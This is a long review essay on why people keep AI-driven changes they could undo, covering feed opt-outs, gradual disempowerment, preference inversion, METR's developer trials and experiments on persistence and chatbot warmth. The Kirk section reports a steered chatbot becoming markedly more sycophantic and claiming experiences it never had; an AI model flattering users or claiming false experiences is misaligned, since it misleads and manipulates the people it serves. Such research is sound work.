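# When people could undo AI-driven change but no longer want to

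## The option to undo and the wish to use it

People sometimes stop wanting to undo a change brought by artificial intelligence even though they still can. The personalised feed on social media is an everyday example. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, software called a recommender system predicts which posts each user will watch or react to, and uses those predictions to choose and order what they see. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer an alternative that does not rely on profiling, and according to the European Commission all three let users disable the personalised feed. Few people seem to use such options. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites researchers who concluded in 2022 that between one and ten percent of users on Twitter, which offered a similar choice, had opted out of the algorithmic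 feed.

Low use is poor evidence of what users want. The same review quotes an internal Meta document from 2021 about like counts, the public tally under each post. When the counts were shown by default, 0.72% of users hid them, but when they were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were comparable, about a third of users would have kept whichever setting they were given.

The switch itself may also work badly. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app or moved between its sections. The District Court of Amsterdam agreed in October that this caused "choice fatigue" and ordered Meta to preserve the user's choice. Meta changed the Dutch version of its apps in January 2026 (Fabbri, *Ineffective by design*, 2026), and an appeals court upheld the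 ruling in March (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). Fabbri ends by asking whether users who get more control over their feeds will use it.

Being able to undo a change and being willing to do so usually go together, but they are distinct. A change has formal reversibility when the law permits people to undo it and the technical means exist. People have the will to reverse a change when they are ready to undo it if they have good reason to. Dutch Instagram users now have fairly complete formal reversibility, but the settings menu doesn't show whether they have the will to reverse. Two further terms describe how use can affect a person. Dependence means that past use has made going without something hard, costly or distressing. Preference change is a change in what a person wants, as distinct from what the person knows or can afford. A smoker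 who longs to quit is dependent, though her preference about smoking may not have changed.

### The argument and its weak steps

Set out in steps, the worry about unused options runs as follows.

1. To control a change, people must be able to reverse course.
2. With many of the changes that AI brings, the law goes on permitting reversal and the technical means survive.
3. Using AI changes what people want, so that they no longer want to go back.
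4. People therefore leave the means of reversal unused.
5. So people have lost control of the change, although nobody took anything away from them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives good support to the link between control and reversal. It defines control as the capacity to choose goals within reach and achieve them dependably. It requires that whoever is in control can keep setting and re-setting goals, and it lists being unable to change one's goals as a way to lose control. It also holds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as the argument requires. But the definition also partly supports the sceptic, because a person who wants the personalised feed and gets it has set a goal and achieved it. She has lost control only if she can no longer set a different goal, and her contentment alone does not show whether she can.

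In practice, law or technology often prevents people from reversing a change, as the Dutch case showed, so it is better to stipulate that reversal is possible than to claim it. Where reversal is illegal or the old machinery is gone, the problem is simply that people lack the means to go back, and there is no need to ask whether they want to.

Evidence that using AI changes what people want is easy to over-read. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday and work tasks people would hand to AI agents, found that those who had already used AI for a task preferred more automation of it. Use may have shifted their wishes, but people who like delegating may also have been the first to try it, or users may have learned that the tool works, which is a change in knowledge. The participants' written answers also weaken the argument. They favoured having the AI do a large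 part of the task while a person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. So they still said they wanted the option to step in, though saying so takes less effort than doing it.

In practice, observers see that people aren't using an option to undo a change and infer that they no longer want to. That inference fails whenever something else explains the disuse. The reverse inference, that people who no longer want to undo a change won't use the option, looks harmless.

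The argument's largest gap is in its conclusion. It does not follow that people have lost control because they do not reverse changes, unless they would leave the option unused even when they had good reason to use it. A homeowner who never touches her fire extinguisher still has control of her kitchen. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this virtual control, where someone does not intervene but would if things went wrong.

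### Why people leave an open option unused

There are at least five reasons, and they call for different remedies.

- People do not notice a reason to use the option. A user who has never wondered what the feed leaves out does not go looking for the switch.
- Using it costs more than it is worth. A hospital may have every right to turn off an AI system that runs its supplies, and no workable substitute for it.
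- Each person would use it only if others did. A student might gladly leave an app if her classmates did not arrange everything there.
- People wish to use it and cannot bring themselves to. One of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of dependence on chatbots, admitted to turning to them too quickly while knowing that doing the work unaided was probably better.
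- People no longer wish to use it. A driver who has followed a navigation app for years may have stopped caring whether he can find his own way.

Only the driver is a pure case of someone who could undo the change but no longer wants to. The hospital is held back by the cost of going back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep both its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it but have no alternative, so that the real issue is "whether delegation remains reversible in practice". The student faces a coordination problem, and the chatbot user wants to undo the change but lacks the self-control to do it.

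People's responses to different remedies give a rough way to tell why they have not undone a change. If a reminder is enough to make them act, they had not noticed. If they act once someone lowers the price or supplies a substitute, cost was holding them back. If they act once everyone can move together, they were waiting for others. People who ask for a lock on their own phone, and then keep to it, had the wish all along. Those who decline all of these remedies may have lost the wish, but some of them will have considered the change and kept it because they found nothing wrong with it, and nobody should count them as having lost anything.

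The personalised feed is a less clear case than it seems of people no longer wanting to undo a change. Three weeks before the European elections of 2024, The Brussels Times reported a poll in which 55% of EU residents were not comfortable with behavioural profiling, the default on the major platforms. Campaigners against the platforms had commissioned the poll, and it is easy to express discomfort in a survey, but the result suggests that many people still mind. One campaigner said that people can turn profiling off but have to look for the setting. Those who do look may be disappointed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 26% of users had tried the content controls on social media and video platforms at least once. Of these, 38% thought their experience had improved and 44% noticed no difference. Users who noticed no difference have a sensible reason not to try other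 controls.

The cases that follow, from a trial with software developers to officials who could overrule a computer, can be sorted by these five reasons, though several fall under more than one. Each case supports the argument only to the extent that inattention, cost, coordination and weak resolve don't explain why people left the option to undo unused.

### Custom, tutelage and machines

The idea that people might keep the power to free themselves but lose the wish to is much older than computers. Étienne de La Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* as a student around 1552, and it was printed in 1576. In it he asks why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him, when they could end his rule by withdrawing their consent. His first explanation is custom. People are like horses that "first bite the bit and later like it", and in time they come to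 believe that their fathers always lived this way. Philosophers now use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that someone forms by adjusting to circumstances without choosing to adjust.

La Boétie also gave a second explanation, which he thought was the real secret of domination. Five or six favourites profit from the tyrant, six hundred profit from the favourites, six thousand profit from the six hundred, and so on until millions have something to lose. These people need not have come to like being ruled, because they benefit from obeying. The idea therefore mixed changed preferences with costs and benefits from the start.

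In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville considered the problem in a country with elections. He feared a mild and provident state that would look after its citizens' pleasures and manage their affairs until they had little use for their own judgment. "The will of man is not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided," he wrote. Citizens would shake off their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then relapse into it. They would use their formal option at every election, but Tocqueville denied that this amounted to governing themselves. He thought the will needs exercise, and that freedom is less necessary in great matters than in small ones, because small ones come up daily and people who never decide them gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. He doubted that such people could choose their governors well. He did not expect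 this condition to last, and thought such a nation would either create freer institutions or fall to a single ruler.

Samuel Butler was the first of the three to put machines in the master's place, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He argued that machines were developing much as species do, only faster, and that people would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, well fed and kindly treated. He called, with some irony, for the destruction of every machine. Anyone who objected that this was impossible, he wrote, would only prove that we had become "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

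The proof does not work, because people who cannot do without machines are dependent on them but may hate being dependent. Acquiescence needs a separate explanation, and Butler came closer to one in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). A fictional writer in the novel gives the case for doing nothing. He argues that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply, that the change will be too gradual to offend anyone's sense of what he is owed, and that no clash of desires between people and machines will ever lead to a fight. The writer then rejects this reasoning with horror and expects his country to destroy three hundred years of mechanical improvements. Butler could thus imagine a people that saw the change coming and still had the will to undo it.

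### Gradual disempowerment

In the current debate over AI, the closest idea to these is gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a loss of human influence that requires neither hostile AI nor a sudden jump in what AI can do. It argues that economies, cultures and states mostly give people roughly what they want because people steer them in two ways. They do so explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI does the work, the implicit influence fades and the explicit influence weakens with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less accountable to those citizens. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when firms use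 the wealth they gain from automation to influence politics and public opinion. In the end, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Most of this mechanism concerns lost leverage, where citizens might want change as much as ever but find that their votes and strikes no longer have any effect. The argument about unused options describes the reverse, where votes and strikes would still work but nobody uses them to seek change. A society could have either problem without the other.

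In their chapter on culture, Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures on both the option to undo AI-driven change and the wish to use it. One is a coordination problem. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, people who abstain miss out on more company and participation. Other pressures act on wishes directly. AI companions can offer more affection and patience than other people do, and the team observes that some users are already working to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI, so some of the people most affected by the change are campaigning to keep it. The team doesn't consider a future full of AI companions and advisers obviously bad in itself, but they object that people would be far less able to steer where culture went next.

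In a footnote to that chapter, Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them", and they point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or unintelligible to many earlier societies. This is a difficulty for their whole account, because they define the alignment of a social system as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want. A system could therefore become better aligned by changing what people want until it matched what the system supplied, and by their definition nothing would have been lost. They reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That seems right, but it replaces wants with welfare as the standard at the point where wants become unreliable, and somebody then has to say what welfare consists of when the people concerned are satisfied.

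They also ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that pressures on each system spill into the others, so any defence of one comes under pressure from the rest. A simpler possibility, from the argument about the will, is that people might notice the change and not mind it.

### Preference inversion and sensible delegation

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) try to specify when not minding dependence on AI becomes a problem. In their model, each task a person delegates to an AI system takes away a little of the practice that maintains an ability. No single delegation matters, and the loss goes unnoticed. Past a point they call the surrender threshold, taking the task back becomes hard because people grow reluctant to switch the assistance off, trust their own judgment less and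 find uncertainty difficult to bear. The end state is preference inversion, in which a person experiences dependence as a preference.

Margondai and colleagues apply the term "preference inversion" only when a person prefers to go on delegating a task, can no longer perform it unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. For example, four drivers might always use a navigation app. The first can still read a map and finds the app quicker. The second has lost the skill, knows it and thinks the trade was a good one. The third has lost the skill, knows it and wishes he had kept it. The fourth has lost the skill, is happy with the app and maintains that he could find his way without it. Only the fourth shows preference inversion. The first two see their situation accurately and are delegating sensibly, and Margondai and colleagues regard their preference as efficiency.

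What counts as sensible also depends on the role. A holidaymaker can lose the skill of map-reading, but an ambulance driver probably should not. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes the phrase "governable dependence" for reliance that people can observe, that suits the role, and that leaves intact the abilities the role still requires. On this view, dependence need not be harmful, but there is a danger that people whose job is to supervise or contest a system may formally remain in the loop while becoming less able to do that job.

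The obvious objection is that people have heard similar warnings before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and civilisation survived writing. Margondai and colleagues give three replies. Writing and calculators took over single functions, whereas AI can take over judgment itself. Many AI products, unlike calculators, are built to keep people using them for as long as possible. And an AI system that remembers its user adapts to that user with every exchange. The first reply seems the strongest. The second describes a commercial motive that broadcasters and tobacco companies also had. The third, as the team acknowledges, does not apply to systems that store nothing about their users.

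Preference inversion is still a theoretical construct, and the evidence that Margondai and colleagues cite mostly concerns lost ability. Their most direct example is a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, whose detection rate in procedures without AI fell after several months of routine work with it. The study does not show that the doctors preferred the AI or denied the decline. The team predicts that as a person delegates more, unaided performance should hold up fairly well and then drop sharply past the threshold, whereas ordinary skill decay would be steady. A long study could refute this prediction. They also expect people to relearn lost skills faster than they first acquired them, so even after their preferences inverted, anyone with the time and the wish to practise could still regain those skills.

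The condition about denial is the hardest to apply. Researchers can test whether a driver still finds his way unaided and compare the result with what he believes about himself. But a driver who "discounts" his loss may be mistaken about how much he has lost, or he may know exactly and consider it unimportant. In the second case, calling his preference inverted would be disagreeing with his values.

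Preference inversion also covers fewer cases than the loss of will on which the argument depends. The first driver is not a case of it, because he can still read a map. But if he would keep following the app even after he knew it had begun to send him the wrong way, he has lost the will to reverse his reliance on it, despite still having the skill.

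## Software developers who did not want to work without AI

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, offered programmers money to do some of their work without AI, and some of them turned it down. These programmers could still work by hand. They had done so for most of their careers, their old tools still worked, and METR asked them to do it for only about half of the tasks they submitted. This seems to be a clear case of people who could go back and no longer wanted to, but that depends on why they were reluctant, and partly on whether AI was helping them.

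### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

METR ran its first trial on AI tools from February to June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR paid $150 an hour for the work. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and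 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that are now long out of date.

The team compared the average time per task when developers could use AI with the average when they could not, adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take. Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had expected the opposite. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

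Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle a little more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues therefore considered whether developers were trading speed for ease, but found the evidence unclear.

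That possibility changes how to interpret the developers' preference for AI. A programmer who finds AI less tiring can sensibly accept working somewhat more slowly. But these developers did not know they were slower, so it is hard to say whether they would have accepted that trade. Of the five reasons for leaving an option unused, the best fit for early 2025 is that people did not notice a reason to use it. The developers had a reason to work by hand, at least on large projects they knew very well, but were unaware of it.

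The result doesn't generalise far. The study had only sixteen participants, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues warned that newcomers to a project, or people starting a small one from scratch, might well be faster with AI. The gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured speed is probably the more durable finding, and it means a programmer's confidence in a tool is weak evidence that the tool helps.

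### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, programs that take an instruction and write, run and correct code over many steps. The design was the same, with a random draw for each task, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. It collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The median participant had ten years of experience.

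In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data gave an unreliable signal. The main reason was that more developers than before were choosing not to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR in a survey that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

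All of this probably makes AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers see only the other eight, where the saving is 10%. The measured saving also shrinks if the developers who gain most from AI stay out of the trial. Unfinished tasks may add to the bias, because developers who abandon no-AI tasks that are going badly remove the slowest cases and make working by hand look faster than it is.

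METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result would establish that AI saved time even if there were no selection bias. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some tasks and developers were missing from the experiment. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for them and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. It used assumptions that favour high speed-ups to see how much selection could matter, and did not present the figure as a best guess.

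Some accounts exaggerated how many developers refused to work without AI. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, also wrote that developers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomised trial. But the trial did take place, and participants completed hundreds of tasks. METR judged that the preference for AI kept only a minority of developers and tasks out of it. Most of the developers METR dealt with were therefore still willing to do some work without AI, for a limited time and a modest fee. METR was concerned about the missing minority because it probably included the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting group for measuring how much AI speeds up research.

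### Whether the preference had become a sensible one

By 2026, the developers who insisted on using AI were probably at least partly right that it made them faster. METR has not produced a clean comparison with unaided work since the second trial, so this conclusion relies on several weaker kinds of evidence.

In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that nobody strictly needs. There are good reasons to discount both figures. Participants in the first trial had overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points, only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains of any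 group.

Kwa instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent about half their time coding before AI, and AI did nothing for the other half, a standard economic model puts the gain in total research output at 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier code and code of little value. He also takes seriously the possibility that researchers produce more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun. Their preference for AI would then not reliably reflect how useful it is, a possibility the 2025 recordings also left open.

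Later in 2026 a METR team spent 11 weeks studying AI development at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with AI assistance tentatively accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Faster work inside a firm may also not yield proportionately more finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more new software.

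METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no group working without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, and the researchers randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design avoids the problem of developers withholding tasks, since everyone does the same one and nobody has to give up AI. However, it measures only progress from one model to the next, not how either compares with working by hand. If experiments like this become the norm, developers and their employers will find it harder to learn whether they have a reason to go back to working without AI.

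### Price, habit or a lost wish

The developers' remarks suggest that they avoided working without AI mostly because it took too long for the pay. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take twenty by hand. Since METR paid by the hour, doing such a task by hand would have earned about $1,000 instead of $100, assuming METR paid for all the time. The developer still held those tasks back, which suggests that eighteen extra hours were worth more than $900 to someone with that much experience. At the first trial's rate, the difference would have been $2,700, and the developer might have submitted them. METR thinks that rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection and that the lower pay contributed. The two trials can't settle how much each mattered, because the tools and the pay changed together. METR has proposed, among other remedies,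 a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly at higher rates. If developers submitted all their tasks at higher rates, the lower pay would explain the selection.

Other remarks sound more like dependence. The same developer said that being assigned to do such a task without AI would be "so painful". Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and said that too much of it would make their head explode. The walk is as long as before and the walker is just as strong, but it feels worse to someone who recently travelled by car. This is a mild form of dependence, but it came with a real gain in speed, and few people would think a commuter had lost control of her life because she disliked walking to work.

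A developer whom METR invited back from the first trial was torn between helping the research and liking to use AI. The developer had probably heard that AI slowed the group down in the first trial, because METR published that result shortly before the second trial began. One remark is very weak evidence, and the tools had improved since the first trial, but this is the only comment METR printed in which a developer gave enjoyment as the reason for reluctance without mentioning speed.

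Employers can also lead developers to use AI heavily, so heavy use is weak evidence of what developers want. The Next Web reported that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees ran AI agents excessively to climb it.

The trials did not test whether developers would give up AI if they had a reason to distrust it. METR offered them money and the chance to contribute to research in return for working without AI. A developer who declined $50 an hour to do so might abandon an AI tool the same day if it deleted a customer's data. The second trial therefore shows that some experienced programmers would want a lot of money to work without AI, but not that they would keep using it whatever happened. The 2026 survey also suggests a strong preference for AI, since its median respondent claimed to be willing to give up 29% of salary to keep it for a month.

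### Taking an AI assistant away without warning

METR's developers had decided for themselves how much to use AI before the trials began, so the trials cannot show whether using AI made them reluctant to stop. To find that out, researchers have to choose at random who uses AI and then take it away.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had a chat assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and immediately get the solution. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and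 the group did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone. Everyone could press a button to skip a problem, and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that pay did not depend on the score.

The second experiment gave 667 people the same kind of problems, and the third gave 201 people reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results for the final three problems, after the assistant was removed.

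| Experiment | People analysed (AI / control) | Solve rate (AI / control) | Skip rate (AI / control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 120 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 308 / 277 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

In all three experiments, people who had just used AI solved fewer problems on their own and skipped more. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap in the first experiment is probably too large. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to ensure that everyone left could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that filter by copying the assistant's answers. It removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group had lost most of its weakest members before the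 comparison while the AI group had kept them.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before any AI appeared and excluding people based on their results. The excluded shares were similar in the two groups, at 11.7% and 12.9%. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen and removed it at the same point as the AI, so that both groups saw a sudden change on the screen. In this version, the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skip rates shrank to 3 points and was not significant. If AI had no effect on skipping, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

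Liu and colleagues suspect that results differed between kinds of user in a way the average does not show. At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used the assistant. Once the assistant was gone, the people who had asked for answers solved the fewest problems and skipped 13% of them, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints and 7% for the control group.

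Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in persistence between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may reflect differences that already existed between them. The researchers also caution that the pattern is not necessarily causal. People who never used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% for the control group, although neither group had received any help from AI. This is probably because abler or keener people were more likely to ignore the assistant. The people who wanted answers may likewise have been less keen from the start. The groups did look alike on the pretest, but its three one-step fraction problems may have been too easy to show who gives up on hard ones.

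The third experiment is better evidence on giving up. The difference in skipping was significant, and the researchers again used a pretest. They also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. But the sample was much smaller, and a single reading question is a weak pretest. Together, the experiments are fairly convincing evidence that a few minutes of ready-made answers makes people do worse immediately afterwards. It is plausible, but less certain, that it also makes them quicker to give up.

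### Lost skill and lost willingness to try

A person can lose the skill to do a task or the willingness to try it, and a skipped problem can reflect either. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who has no idea how to multiply two fractions gains nothing by guessing, and people on a fixed fee earn more per minute by finishing sooner. Both reasons to skip also applied to the control group, so the difference between the groups is still informative, but it may partly reflect people who skipped because they had become less able.

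The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much skipping contributed to the gap in solve rates. Dividing the solve rate by the share of problems people attempted gives their success rate when they tried. This was 71% for the AI group and 83% for the control group in the first experiment, 79% and 83% in the second, and 83% and 90% in the third, so people who had just used AI did worse even when they tried. If they had skipped no more often than the control group, and had solved the extra problems at the same rate as the ones they tried, more than half of each gap would have remained. The gap would have narrowed from 17 points to about 11 in the first experiment, from 6 to about 4 in the second, and from 13 to about 7 in the third. Skipping probably contributed even less than these figures suggest, because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest.

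The remainder may also be skill that people in the AI group never gained, rather than skill they lost. The control group had practised on the earlier problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had practised very little. Failing to gain a skill still matters, but it differs from the decline of the colonoscopy doctors, who had the skill before they began using AI.

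METR's developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, had mostly kept the ability to work without AI but had become reluctant to do so for the pay on offer. The programmer who estimated that a task would take twenty hours by hand assumed that he or she could do it. People who have the skill but are unwilling to use it can go back as soon as they have a good enough reason. People who have lost the skill need time and practice, and have to want it enough to put up with being bad at the work for a while. Those who lack both the skill and the willingness are in the worst position. Lost willingness is also easy to overlook, because an employer who tests whether staff can still do the job by hand will find that they can.

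Liu and colleagues propose two ways in which using AI might reduce willingness. First, quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. The developer who compared hand-coding to walking across the city described something very similar. Each task a person hands over would then make the next one feel heavier. Second, people who always have help may never find out what they can do alone, and so underrate themselves. In preference inversion, people make the opposite mistake and overrate what they could still do unaided. The experiments tested neither explanation directly.

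A session of about 15 minutes also cannot show that the effect lasts. Participants worked on the final problems immediately after losing the assistant, and nobody tested them again later. Their sense of effort may have returned to normal by the evening, just as 30 miles an hour feels slow only briefly to a driver who has left a motorway. The effect might instead build up over months of daily use, or fade as people learn when to rely on AI. Liu and colleagues leave these questions open and call for experiments over many sessions.

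The study's design also limits the result. Participants were doing exercises set by a stranger, for a fee that did not depend on their results, and people who skip a fraction problem under those conditions may persist at work they care about. Some may simply have been annoyed when the assistant vanished. No group used a human tutor or a calculator for the same stretch and then lost it, so the drop may follow the loss of any very good helper. The researchers never offered the assistant back, so the skip rate does not measure how many people wanted it. Some people may have missed it badly but still struggled through the last three problems, and others may have skipped them only because they wanted to be finished.

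## A month with a chatbot built to seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked people more directly whether they wanted to go on using AI. The team, largely from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, paid British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some had a warm, confiding chatbot and others a cold, formal one. By the end, people with a warm chatbot found it slightly less engaging than at first, but were more inclined than the others to seek AI companionship in future.

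### Setting the warmth

Developers often set a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can talk it into behaving differently. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the signals inside a model as it processed text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it, until adding the vector made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. They could vary the strength of the effect by adding or subtracting more or less of the vector. At +1 the model joked, simulated emotion, claimed experiences it had never had and showed an interest in the user's life. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta, its developer, had released it. The trial used these three settings, plus −0.5 and +0.5.

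In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, the steered model hardly changed, while models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. In a preliminary study, 297 people found each step up in steering strength warmer, with little loss of coherence. But steering also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with the user. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as steering strength increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than the trial used. Flattery may therefore explain some of the warm models' effects on people.

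The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population by age, gender and race. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to either emotional and personal conversations or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most of the results. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and 1,820 people completed the trial. Another 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same models, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

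### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a drug user can crave a drug that gives less and less pleasure. When people leave an option unused, we normally assume they are getting something out of what they keep choosing instead. That assumption is less safe if wanting can grow while liking shrinks.

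Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people, after every conversation, to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly through what they call separation distress, asking participants each Friday how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. At the start and end of the month, participants also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future.

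In the first conversation, people rated the warm models (+0.5 and +1) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from the warm models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session as people got used to them. Developers who train a model on ratings from single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm manner a month later. Participants considered warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout.

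Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week for everyone, slightly faster with warmer models, and was 6 points higher on average with the warm models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been more a reaction to the ending than a steadily growing attachment. The end of a paid daily routine could also explain why distress rose among people with cold models, but not why it was higher among those with warm models.

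At the end of the month, people who had used a warm model rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with debates about policy. Both wanting and liking peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Commercial chatbots may already have been close to this peak. The team tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median model from 2025 was about as warm as the team's own model at a setting of 0.28.

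Using a warm model for a month did not measurably improve or worsen people's emotional and social health compared with using a cold one. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended it in very slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Conversations with a warm model improved people's mood more at the time, but the improvement shrank over the month.

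Kirk and colleagues also estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant, because averages can hide cases where the two moved in opposite directions.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |
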